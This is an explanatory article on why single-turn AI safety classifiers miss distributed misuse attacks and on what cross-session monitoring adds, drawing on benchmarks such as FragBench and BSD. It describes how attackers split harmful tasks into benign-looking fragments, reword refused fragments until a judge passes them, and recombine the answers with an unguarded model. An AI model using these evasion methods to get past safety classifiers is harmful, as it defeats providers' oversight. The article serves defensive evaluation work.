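# Single-turn safety classifiers and distributed misuse: why they score near chance and what context adds

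## What does a single-turn classifier see, and what is a distributed attack?

A safety classifier is a program that reads text going into or out of an AI model and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants run classifiers alongside the main model because training the model to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. Many classifiers are single-turn, meaning they judge one prompt, or one prompt with its answer, and have no access to anything else the user has asked. A distributed attack exploits that limit by splitting a harmful task into several requests, each ordinary enough to pass, and combining the answers afterwards. In some tests of such attacks, single-turn classifiers do hardly better than guessing. This may be partly because they lack information about the other requests, and partly because of how developers train classifiers and how researchers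 build the tests.

### Inputs, position and threshold

Most current safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to classify text instead of answering it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described an early and widely used one, built at Meta. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the format for the verdict. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the categories that the text violates. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of that first word serves as the classifier's score. *ProGuard* (2025) uses much the same scheme for text and images, with a query, an optional response and a fixed list of categories.

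A guard model with this design can read more than one turn. Llama Guard, for example, accepts as many turns of a conversation as fit in its input. But to build its training data, Inan and colleagues took only the first human message from each conversation in an existing dataset and generated a new response to it. "Single-turn" therefore describes how developers train and run a guard model at least as much as the model itself.

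An input classifier checks the user's prompt, an output classifier checks the main model's answer, and a system can use either or both. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks only the prompt, before the main model receives it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two systems at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Both systems checked all of the text, but the older one used separate input and output classifiers, so no single classifier had the prompt and the answer together. The newer one used a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer along with the prompt that produced it. Hired testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the newer one over 226,000, which is roughly half the rate. The counts are small and the two systems guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham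 and colleagues doubt that the difference in models matters much.

The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts on everything that scores at or above it. To limit refusals of honest users, Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a coarser choice. Its guard model labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator can run it in a strict mode that treats controversial text as unsafe or a loose mode that lets it through. Crossing a threshold doesn't always lead to a refusal. In a later version of Anthropic's system, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate classifier, and only the second can block.

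### How a distributed attack differs from other misuse

In a distributed attack, a user pursues a harmful aim through several requests, called fragments, that each look ordinary. A harmless plan can have the same structure. For example, a user might ask a chatbot over time for a list of hit songs from 1986, a cake recipe that serves twenty, a polite note asking colleagues to keep Friday evening free, and whether restaurants usually let guests decorate a back room. People ask such things every day, but together these requests suggest a surprise party for somebody born in 1986. Each fragment also has a matched benign request, which is the same question from somebody with an honest purpose, such as a disc jockey who wants the songs or a baker who wants the recipe. Even the full set leaves some doubt, since a school reunion would produce much the same four requests.

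Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) formally define a distributed attack in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. An attacker with a harmful intent *h* writes a sequence of requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together accomplish *h*, though no single request does. In their harmful examples, *k* ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. The definition does not require each request to look harmless. A request that is insufficient for the whole task can still look suspicious, which gives a single-turn classifier something to detect. How ordinary the requests look depends on the task and the attacker's skill.

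Most papers use the term "decomposition attacks", while *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reserves "distributed" for attacks whose pieces run in separate sessions under different user accounts. A broader sense of "distributed", which covers fragments in one conversation or across many accounts, makes it easier to compare monitors that read different amounts of context.

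A jailbreak, by contrast, disguises a single forbidden request by wording or arranging the prompt so that the model gives an answer its safeguards should have stopped. However heavily it is disguised, the request is still in the text that the classifier reads, so a better classifier can in principle learn to recognise it. This is true even when an attacker scatters the request across a single long prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable once the model begins to answer.

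Gradual escalation lies between the two. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a known method, Crescendo, in which the user makes a series of innocuous requests and reaches the harmful content once the conversation has built up enough context. Each turn may look safe on its own, so a detector has to read the dialogue history to follow the drift. The harmful content does eventually appear in the provider's records, whereas in a distributed attack it need not. In the threat model of *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker sends the fragments to a capable, well-guarded model and combines the answers with a weaker, unguarded model on a private machine, so the capable model's provider holds only the fragments.

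Harm can also come from repetition. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing an interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The requests in a click farm may all be identical, in which case the only sign of their purpose is how many there are.

### Observation scope and state

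A monitor is any system that watches traffic for misuse, and a single-turn classifier is the simplest kind. A monitor's observation scope is what it may read before it decides. Most designs use one of four scopes: one turn, one conversation, one user's history, or traffic across accounts. In the party example, a monitor that reads whole conversations can see all four questions if they come in one chat. If the user opens a new chat for each question over a month, the monitor needs the user's history to see them together. If four friends divide the questions among themselves, each friend's history contains a single harmless request, and the monitor has to compare accounts that may have no visible connection.

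Each wider scope depends on something the provider may not have. Linking a user's history requires a stable identity, which Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues state as an assumption of their defence. This assumption often fails when another company builds a product on top of the model. Identifiers for that company's users let Anthropic pinpoint violations more precisely, but according to Anthropic's help page on *API safeguards tools*, the company can choose whether to send them. The page recommends hashing (scrambling) any identifiers sent, to protect privacy.

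A monitor's scope, or how much text it reads at once, is separate from its state. A stateless monitor judges each request afresh, while a stateful monitor also uses information it has kept from earlier requests. In an ordinary chat, the application sends the whole transcript to the model with each new message, so a stateless monitor can read an entire conversation without storing anything. When the fragments of an attack are in different conversations, connecting them requires keeping evidence from one conversation to the next. The amount kept can be small. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues keep up to thirty of a user's most suspicious prompts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor groups similar sessions from different accounts and saves the suspicious ones in each group.

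### Measuring a detector

The table shows invented results for two detectors on a test with 100 fragments and 1,000 benign requests. It gives each detector's results at a strict threshold, which flags few inputs, and at a loose one, which flags many more.

| Detector and threshold | Fragments flagged (of 100) | Benign requests flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | AUC |
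|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, strict | 10 | 90 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Weak, loose | 80 | 780 | 80% | 78% | 9% | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Strong, strict | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 91% | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Strong, loose | 80 | 50 | 80% | 5% | 62% | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Recall, which many papers call "detection rate", is the share of fragments that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 10 out of 100 in the top row. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low unless both are fairly high.

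AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a detector ranks fragments above benign requests, independent of any one threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fragment higher than a randomly chosen benign request, so 1.0 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. For each detector in the table, it consists of straight lines joining the points for the detector's two thresholds and the two ends of the plot.

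At the strict threshold both detectors catch only 10% of the fragments, but for different reasons. The weak detector flags benign requests almost as often as fragments, and moving its threshold only raises or lowers both rates together. The strong detector ranks fragments well above benign requests, but its operator has set a very high threshold. At the looser setting it catches 80% of fragments with a false-positive rate of 5%. Readers therefore need the false-positive rate to tell whether a low detection rate reflects near-chance performance or a good detector tuned to avoid flagging benign requests. High detection rates need the same check, since the weak detector also reaches 80%. Detection rates also depend on how researchers choose the attacks. *FragBench* (2026), for instance, released only attacks whose fragments a single-turn judge had already accepted.

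F1 can hide the problem even though it combines precision and recall. On a test in which half the items are harmful, a program that labels everything "unsafe" has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, yet it cannot tell harmful items from harmless ones. F1 also depends on the threshold and on how the test defines "unsafe". On two public sets of prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model has F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.91 in strict mode, and 0.83 and 0.76 in loose mode. The Qwen Team's headline average of 0.90 uses the better mode for each test set, which an operator with one stream of live traffic cannot do.

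Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is misuse. If the same 100 fragments are mixed into a million benign requests instead of a thousand, the strong detector at its strict threshold still catches 10 fragments and flags 0.1% of benign traffic. But that 0.1% is now 1,000 requests instead of one, so precision drops from 91% to about 1%. Recall, the false-positive rate and AUC do not change. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out for this reason and report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%. That ceiling is lenient for a system that blocks people automatically, and is a hundred times the refusal rate to which Cunningham and colleagues tuned theirs. AUC also has a weakness, because it averages over every threshold, including many that no provider would tolerate, so two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely at a false-positive rate of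 0.1%.

A false-positive rate should also come with a description of the benign items used to measure it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version of Anthropic's system, reports false-positive rates of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder one. For distributed attacks, the hardest test is to distinguish fragments from matched benign requests, because a detector that can tell fragments about chemistry from questions about cooking may have learned only to recognize the subject.

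Measured performance can also depend on whether flags are counted per message or per conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study of emotional conversations with chatbots, counts a classifier as activated for a whole conversation if any message activates it, and warns that false positives then rise with conversation length. The same problem arises in attack detection. At its strict threshold, the weak detector flags 10% of single fragments. If its errors on different requests are independent, it flags at least one fragment in 52% of seven-fragment attacks, but it also flags 48% of honest seven-request conversations.

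## Where does the near-chance result come from?

*FragBench* makes one of the clearest claims of near-chance performance on distributed attacks. Its abstract states that a single-turn judge is near chance on the benchmark's fragments "by construction". The researchers reworded fragments until the judge accepted them, so it was bound to score badly on the finished collection. They also trained detectors that link events across sessions, and these reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. The judge and the detectors were tested very differently, so the large gap between their results can be misleading.

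### From incident reports to fragments

*FragBench* takes its 24 campaigns from public reports of cyber incidents. One is GTG-1002, an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI coding agent did 80–90% of the work. Another is PROMPTSTEAL, malware that queried a language model during a live attack. The prompts, however, are synthetic. A generator produced the fragments to reconstruct what an attacker might have asked, and some campaigns had no known AI involvement, such as the 2025 ransomware attack on the Canadian utility Nova Scotia Power.

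For each campaign, the researchers wrote a template listing the stages of the intrusion and the fragments in each stage. They filled in different details, such as file names, to produce 100 variations per campaign and 25,400 fragments in all, or between ten and eleven per variation. They then ran the fragments through AI models connected to 24 simulated tool servers, which imitate tasks such as reading files, scanning a network and sending email. The targets were mock-ups on a private network. The runs produced 649,076 logged events, including 93,280 tool calls.

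The benchmark keeps the fragments in order, the judge's verdict on each one, and the logs of what happened when the models acted on them. It also includes matched benign sessions, which involve the same kinds of files and systems as the attacks but have legitimate goals. This is more than most benchmarks record, and it lets other researchers test monitors that read tool activity as well as monitors that read prompts.

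When the judge refused a fragment, a language model reworded it until the judge accepted it or the attempts ran out. According to *FragBench*, every attack in the release gets past single-prompt filtering and still runs from start to finish in the simulated environment.

### What selection does to recall

This kind of selection drives a classifier's recall towards zero however good the classifier is. Suppose a judge flags 60% of raw fragments and 5% of benign prompts. On a test with 1,000 of each, it flags 600 fragments and 50 benign prompts, so it is imperfect but useful. A researcher then discards the 600 flagged fragments and publishes the other 400 with the same benign prompts. On this new test, the same judge still flags 50 benign prompts but none of the fragments, so its recall falls from 60% to 0%. It now does slightly worse than guessing, because every prompt it flags is benign.

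Rewording the flagged fragments has nearly the same effect and leaves a larger collection. If the researcher rewords all 600 and gets 580 of them past the judge, keeping the other 20 brings the test back to 1,000 fragments. The judge flags only those 20, so its recall is 2%.

We learn little about other judges from the new test. Suppose a second judge also flags 60% of raw fragments. If its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it will flag about 240 of the 400 surviving fragments, which is still a recall of 60%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it will flag none.

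A judge with zero recall at one threshold can still rank inputs usefully. Suppose the first judge gives every input a low, middle or high score and flags only the high ones. Among the 1,000 benign prompts, 800 score low, 150 middle and 50 high. Among the 1,000 raw fragments, 150 score low, 250 middle and 600 high. After the researcher removes the high-scoring fragments, 400 remain, and the judge flags none of them. If an operator also flagged middle scores, the judge would catch 250 of the 400 (62.5%) but would flag 20% of benign prompts. Removing the high-scoring fragments lowers the judge's AUC from 0.86 to 0.70, which is still well above chance.

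The judges in *FragBench* answer "allow", "refuse" or "ambiguous", and the results give only the share of fragments that each judge passes. They include no AUC and no false-positive rate on the benign sessions, so "near chance" is an inference from how the researchers selected the fragments. This inference is sound for the judges' verdicts, since a judge that passes nearly every fragment cannot be flagging fragments much more often than benign prompts. It is less secure for a finer score from the same judge, which might still rank fragments higher than benign prompts.

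### What the judges' pass rates establish

The researchers used three judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's guard model. The table shows the share of fragments that each judge passed in two randomly chosen campaigns. One is PROMPTSTEAL, and the other reconstructs a fraud in which North Korean workers obtain remote IT jobs under false identities. The "before" column covers the fragments as first written. The same model reworded the fragments in every row.

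| Campaign | Judge | Passed before rewording | Passed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-worker fraud | Llama Guard 4 | 97.5% | 100% |
| IT-worker fraud | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.9% | 100% |
| IT-worker fraud | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% | 98.8% |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Llama Guard 4 | 63.1% | 93.6% |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 99.6% |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8% | 93.2% |

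The right-hand column shows that it is not hard to find fragments that pass a capable judge. According to the benchmark, these fragments also still work, at least against simulated targets. This is enough to refute the claim that a single-turn classifier alone can stop distributed attacks.

The "before" column is closer to the case of an attacker who splits a task and sends the pieces without testing them first. *FragBench* summarises the change as a rise from about 60% to nearly 100%, but the starting point depends heavily on phrasing. Averaged over six wordings of each fragment, Opus passed about 71% before the rewording and Sonnet about 81%. On PROMPTSTEAL, Llama Guard 4 passed between 19% and 93%, depending on the wording.

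So Opus and Sonnet flagged roughly 29% and 19% of fragments that nobody had yet adapted to them. If flags were independent across fragments, an eleven-fragment attack would set off at least one flag 98% of the time with Opus and 90% with Sonnet. They probably aren't independent, since some stages of an intrusion look more suspicious than others, and that would make the true figures lower. Benign sessions would set off flags too, and without a false-positive rate we can't tell how much less often. Still, these judges were detecting something in the original fragments that was largely removed from the finished benchmark.

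There is still a good argument for testing on selected attacks, because an attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. A test limited to first attempts would make the judge look safer than it is. The search is also cheap, since the entire project, with all 24 campaigns, cost about $5,000 in computing and model fees. But searching can expose the attacker, which pass rates don't measure. If the classifier runs inside a provider's service, every refused attempt is a flagged request in that provider's records, and a monitor that keeps a user's history can count them. The detectors in *FragBench* didn't have this evidence because their input contains only tool events.

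To measure how often unselected attacks succeed, a benchmark has to choose its attacks without regard to whether a classifier accepted the fragments. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, for instance, select whole harmful tasks that leading models consistently refuse.

### Would a different judge also fail?

All three judges in *FragBench* did badly, but the researchers tested each one on fragments they had reworded to pass that particular judge. They did not report how a judge does on fragments reworded to pass a different one.

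The pass rates before rewording give a partial answer. On PROMPTSTEAL, Sonnet passed 74.1% of the original fragments and Opus passed 47.8%. If both judges read the same fragments, Opus must have flagged more than a third of those Sonnet passed (at least 26.3 of the 74.1 percentage points). In the IT-worker campaign, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 7%. Opus would therefore still have some recall in both campaigns if a benchmark discarded everything Sonnet flagged, and its recall on PROMPTSTEAL would be substantial. Rewording may have a different effect, since a change that makes a request look harmless to one model could easily do the same for another.

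*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. Its benchmark has two versions of 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions. A judge that reads one session at a time flagged all 26 original attacks. Azarafrooz then had a model reword the flagged sessions to get them past that judge, which flagged only 14 of the reworded attacks. The benign sessions and the labels are identical in both versions, so the drop comes from the rewording alone. A second monitor, which reads the messages from every session together, also lost about half its recall, catching only 13 of the 26 reworded attacks, even though the rewording did not target it. Azarafrooz attributes this to the difficulty of picking out an attack among many harmless messages. Missing text was not the cause, because all the messages fit in the model's context window. But both versions contain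 about the same amount of harmless traffic, so the rewording probably made the attacks harder to pick out.

Both monitors and the rewording used Claude models, so the experiment cannot show whether a guard model from another developer would also have failed. With 26 attacks, a difference of a few detections could be luck. The perfect score on the original version is also less impressive than it sounds, because an attack contains about four harmful messages on average, so the judge has several chances to catch it.

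### How the graph detectors work

The detectors in *FragBench* take a graph as input, not prompts. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). Here, each node is one tool-use event, either a model's call to a tool or the result that came back.

Within a session, three kinds of edge link a call to its result, an event to the one immediately after it, and an event to the latest earlier event in that session. Two other kinds can connect different sessions. One joins events that mention the same file path, web address, host name or IP address, with less weight for common ones, such as a temporary folder. The other joins events whose arguments (the text the model passes to the tool) are nearly identical. The graph stores the user's identity with each node but has no edge for it, so two sessions from one account stay unconnected unless they share a resource or have nearly identical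 arguments.

Each node is described by 121 numbers. Of these, 29 describe the event itself, including whether it succeeded, how many bytes it involved, where it came in the session and which common tool it used. The other 92 summarise the events directly connected to it, for example how many there are, which tools they used and how many failed.

Four of the seven detectors are graph neural networks, which update their description of each node by combining it with the descriptions of its neighbours. They do this twice, so information can travel across two edges. The four differ in how they combine the neighbours' descriptions. GCN scales each neighbour's contribution by how many connections the nodes have, GraphSAGE averages the neighbours and keeps the result separate from the node's own description, GAT learns a weight for each neighbour, and GIN adds them up. The other three detectors are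 classical methods, namely a support vector machine (SVM), a small ordinary neural network (MLP) and gradient-boosted decision trees (GBT). They use the same 121 numbers as input but cannot gather any more information along the edges.

Every detector estimates the probability that an event belongs to an attack. The F1 scores are therefore "event-level" and measure how well a detector labels individual events, not how many attacks it catches or users it identifies. The table shows each detector's F1 on all campaigns pooled, on GTG-1002, and on Operation Dream Job, which has only 16 fragments and involves reconnaissance against the defence sector. For each single-campaign score, the researchers tested the detector on that campaign's events plus all the benign test events.

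| Detector | F1, all campaigns | F1, GTG-1002 | F1, Dream Job | Accuracy, Dream Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.956 | 0.814 | 0.063 | 94.7% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.948 | 0.778 | 0.051 | 93.2% |
| GIN | 0.937 | 0.733 | 0.041 | 91.5% |
| GAT | 0.936 | 0.757 | 0.047 | 92.6% |
| MLP | 0.905 | 0.629 | 0.025 | 85.9% |
| SVM | 0.881 | 0.596 | 0.023 | 84.5% |
| GBT | 0.878 | 0.589 | 0.019 | 84.4% |

The graph networks beat the best classical method by three to five points on the pooled test, so following the edges beyond each event's immediate neighbours seems to help. The classical methods still do fairly well with only a summary of those neighbours.

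In the Dream Job columns, GCN has an accuracy of 94.7% but an F1 of only 0.063. Nearly all events in that test are benign, so accuracy is roughly the share of benign events that the detector doesn't flag. GCN therefore flags about 5% of benign events, and GBT about 16%. If GCN caught every attack event, this F1 would mean that only about 3% of its flags were correct. *FragBench* reasonably attributes the low F1 to the small number of attack events rather than to weak features. But misuse is rare in real traffic too, so the Dream Job result may be a better guide to precision in deployment than the pooled score.

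The pooled test is much more favourable. The published scores imply that roughly half of its events belong to attacks, and on such a test a program that flags everything has an F1 of about 0.7. Scores of 0.88 to 0.96 are well above that, but less impressive than they would be against a baseline of zero. A false-positive rate of 5% per event would also be hard for a provider to tolerate, because a single legitimate session can contain dozens of events. *FragBench* proposes grouping linked events into chains and scoring each chain by its most suspicious event, which would make false alarms more common in long chains. It reports no results for whole chains.

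### Familiar campaigns and artificial benign sessions

The researchers trained the detectors on 70% of the data and tested them on the remaining 30%. They kept all events from the same sample on one side of the split, so no detector was tested on a run it had seen in training. But the samples are variations on 24 templates, and every campaign appears in both parts. A detector tested on GTG-1002 had trained on other variations of GTG-1002, with the same stages but different details. The F1 scores therefore measure how well the detectors recognise known campaigns. This is somewhat useful because attackers reuse methods, but a provider also needs to catch campaigns that nobody has reported. Holding out whole campaigns, for example by training on 20 and testing on the other four, would measure how well the detectors do that.

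The benign sessions could also have made detection easier. The attack events came from models operating simulated tools, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the benign sessions and nobody executed them. Running tools produces errors, retries and outputs of irregular length, and a session invented by a model may be tidier. Such differences would show up in the detectors' inputs, which include byte counts, success flags and the number of failed neighbouring events. A detector could then score well by telling executed sessions from invented ones, without learning anything about misuse. *FragBench* lists as a limitation the more general possibility that the benign data differ from the attacks in ways the researchers did not measure.

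*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found differences of this kind in collections of prompts. Using internal features of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, a logistic regression (a simple classifier) identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 95.4% accuracy on unseen prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A detector trained on harmful prompts from some datasets and benign prompts from others can therefore learn to recognise the dataset. This experiment used prompts, not tool logs, so it shows that the risk is serious but not that the detectors in *FragBench* took the shortcut.

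Azarafrooz took more precautions. That benchmark embeds both attack and benign messages in long stretches of ordinary text, so length doesn't distinguish them. It also includes 14 benign scenarios that resemble attacks when read across sessions, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more approval request. It reports false alarms on these scenarios separately from those on ordinary work.

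Fixing both problems would still not show how much the links between sessions contribute. The graph detectors differ from the single-turn judge in several ways besides how much context they use. They read tool activity instead of prompts, and they were trained on labelled examples of the same campaigns. The researchers had also adapted the fragments to get past the judge but not the detectors. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and *FragBench* reports no run with the cross-session edges removed. Training the same detectors on only the 29 numbers that describe a single event would show how well they do without context. Adding the edges within a session, and then the edges between sessions, would show what each contributes.

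## How do classifiers score on fragments that were not selected to pass them?

Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), which Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues posted in June 2025 and later revised, selects whole questions rather than fragments, so it avoids the selection effect in *FragBench*. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a 2024 version of Meta's guard model, has an AUC of 0.60 on BSD's fragments, which is slightly better than guessing. General-purpose models refused more than half of the same isolated fragments, so missing context only partly explains the guard model's low score.

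### How BSD chooses its questions

BSD's attacker uses a strong, guarded model and a weak, unguarded one. Brown and colleagues measure what the attacker gains from the strong model as "misuse uplift", the difference between two success rates:

uplift = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak)

Here *r*(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*(weak) is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model could complete 90% of the tasks, the uplift could not exceed 10 percentage points, so the tasks have to be too hard for the weak model. The strong model also has to refuse them, or the attacker would have no reason to split them up.

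To find such tasks, Brown and colleagues started from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the questions to be more harmful, which produced 4,800 candidates, and applied three filters:

- DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions.
- Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
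- Two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, had to answer wrongly in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions.

The appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total, but the final 50 questions are the same. The same process also produced a set of 15 cybersecurity questions.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is right, especially since GPT-4.1 also wrote the questions. But the questions seem to require real knowledge. Across ten models, BSD scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for the original WMDP biology questions.

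The table shows how many of the 50 biology questions an attacker answered correctly with Qwen2.5-7B as the weak model. "Best jailbreak" is the most successful of four methods, and "fragments" is the better of two ways of splitting the question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
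| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, and the weak model does little better than that. Some of the direct scores are lower because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Splitting made the most difference with GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks well but still gave roughly 25 points of uplift through fragments. With the two Claude models and Gemini, the best jailbreak worked about as well as fragments or better, so the main reason to use fragments would be to avoid detection.

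Uplift also depends on how capable the weak model is. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, the larger model answered 73% of the questions unaided, and sending fragments to GPT-5 added nothing. With Llama-3.1-405B the uplift was 37 points, partly because that model refused some of the questions. Open models have improved since then, so attackers probably have less to gain on these questions today. The uplift was already smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

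### Llama Guard's scores on single fragments

To test detection, Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to split both the BSD questions and ordinary WMDP questions into fragments. The classifier scores one fragment at a time and should score those from BSD higher. They ran the same test on jailbreak prompts built from the two sets of questions.

| Classifier | AUC on fragments | AUC on jailbreaks |
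|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B after training on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The released model does poorly on both tasks. A jailbreak prompt contains the whole harmful request, so missing context can't explain an AUC of 0.71. Llama Guard evidently has trouble telling these biology questions apart even when they are complete, and this probably lowers its score on fragments too. The gap between the two columns, 0.11 before training and 0.13 after it, is the fairest measure of how much difficulty splitting adds.

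For the second row, Brown and colleagues gave the defender 20% of the safe and unsafe prompts as training data, all written by the same model that wrote the test prompts. A provider would rarely know an attacker's method so well. Still, the rise from 0.60 to 0.76 suggests that single fragments contain a usable signal that the released model did not detect. The trained version also ranks prompts for BSD's user-level buffer, which stores a user's most suspicious prompts.

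Brown and colleagues also recorded Llama-3-8B's internal activations on the prompts and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. Jailbreaks landed near the refused questions, while most fragments landed near the WMDP questions that models answer. Splitting a question into more pieces made the pieces look more benign. The map loses a lot of detail, so it is weaker evidence than the AUCs, but it supports the same conclusion.

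### What the labels can distort

BSD labels each fragment by the dataset its parent question came from. All fragments of BSD questions count as unsafe because safety-trained models consistently refuse those questions, and all fragments of WMDP questions count as safe because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of those questions. In effect, the classifier has to guess from one fragment whether a safety-trained model would have refused the parent question.

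This can give a good classifier a low score. A dangerous question may depend on facts that appear in any textbook, and a fragment asking for one of them is harmless by itself. Suppose half of the "unsafe" fragments are like this and nobody could tell them from the "safe" ones. A classifier that recognises all the remaining unsafe fragments would rank those above the safe ones every time, and the harmless ones above the safe ones half the time, for an AUC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In that case the trained Llama Guard, at 0.76, would be about as good as a single-turn classifier can get.

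The labels can also make a poor classifier look good. The BSD questions differ from the WMDP questions in more than harmfulness, because GPT-4.1 rewrote them and Brown and colleagues aimed the second round at ten harmful topics that the first had not covered. A classifier trained on both sets can learn these differences in wording and subject, much as the one in *When Benchmarks Lie* learned to recognise datasets. With only 50 questions, fragments of the same question could also easily fall in both the training and test data, which would raise the score of a classifier that remembered the question. Both problems affect the trained classifiers' scores more than the released model's 0.60.

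The comparison is still demanding. WMDP questions cover the same fields as BSD questions, so a classifier can't do well just by noticing that a prompt is about biology.

### How many fragments do models refuse?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of the BSD fragments, and GPT-5 answered 48.3%. Both models refused nearly all of the complete questions, so splitting the questions clearly helped the attacker. But each model still declined more than half of the fragments without seeing the attacker's other requests, which suggests that most fragments were recognizably objectionable on their own.

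We can compare these refusals with Llama Guard's scores by treating each refusal as a flag. Brown and colleagues describe the WMDP fragments as ones that frontier models answer without refusal, so suppose Claude refuses none of them. Claude then ranks an unsafe fragment above a safe one whenever it refuses the unsafe one, and the remaining pairs are ties, which count as half. Its AUC would be 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79, compared with 0.60 for the released Llama Guard and 0.76 for the trained one. GPT-5's AUC would be about 0.76.

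The benchmark kept only questions that a Claude model had refused, which is the reverse of the selection in *FragBench*. This gives Claude an advantage on the questions and probably raises its refusal rate on the fragments too. However, GPT-5 was not used to choose the questions, and its rate is nearly as high.

The model that did the splitting, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and may also have left more clues than a skilled attacker would. In one of the cybersecurity examples that Brown and colleagues print, two of the three fragments still mention sending a file's contents to an outside server. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model twice the size of Qwen2.5-7B, with its tendency to refuse removed, to split 600 harmful goals into five questions each. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, answered 79.0% of these questions without reservation, partly refused 19.2% and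 fully refused 1.8%. Across all eight models tested, 89.7% of the answers contained no refusal.

The two tests differ in several ways, so the lower refusal rate doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 is less careful than GPT-5. The goals in the newer test span several kinds of harm, whereas the BSD fragments all concern biology, where model developers are especially cautious. The newer fragments may also be better disguised. The comparison does show that no single refusal rate holds for fragments in general.

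According to Liao and colleagues, a model that partially refuses a request can detect a risk and still reveal pieces that are useful once the attacker combines them. But a partial refusal is nearly as informative to a monitor as a full one, because it shows that the model detected a possible risk. A provider that logged both kinds of refusal would have a signal on about a fifth of the fragments sent to GPT-5.2. Liao and colleagues give no refusal rate for matched benign requests, so we can't tell how many honest users would trigger the same signal.

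### When the classifier can see the combined answer

Some attackers also ask the strong model to combine the pieces. The harm then appears in a single exchange, so a single-turn classifier that reads the model's answer is much more likely to catch it. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack of this kind, which asks a model four harmless-looking questions and then asks it to combine its answers. The classifiers read only the last request and the last answer.

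Jeon and colleagues mainly compared two kinds of language model. A decoder, such as Llama Guard or a chatbot, processes text from left to right and generates words. An encoder processes the whole input at once and returns only a score, so it can be much smaller and faster. The team trained two encoders, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on the majority verdicts of seven other safety judges. The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of harmful cases in the split-question attack, and the larger one missed 11.6%. Across all four types of attack in the test, they missed 42.2% and 14.6%, respectively.

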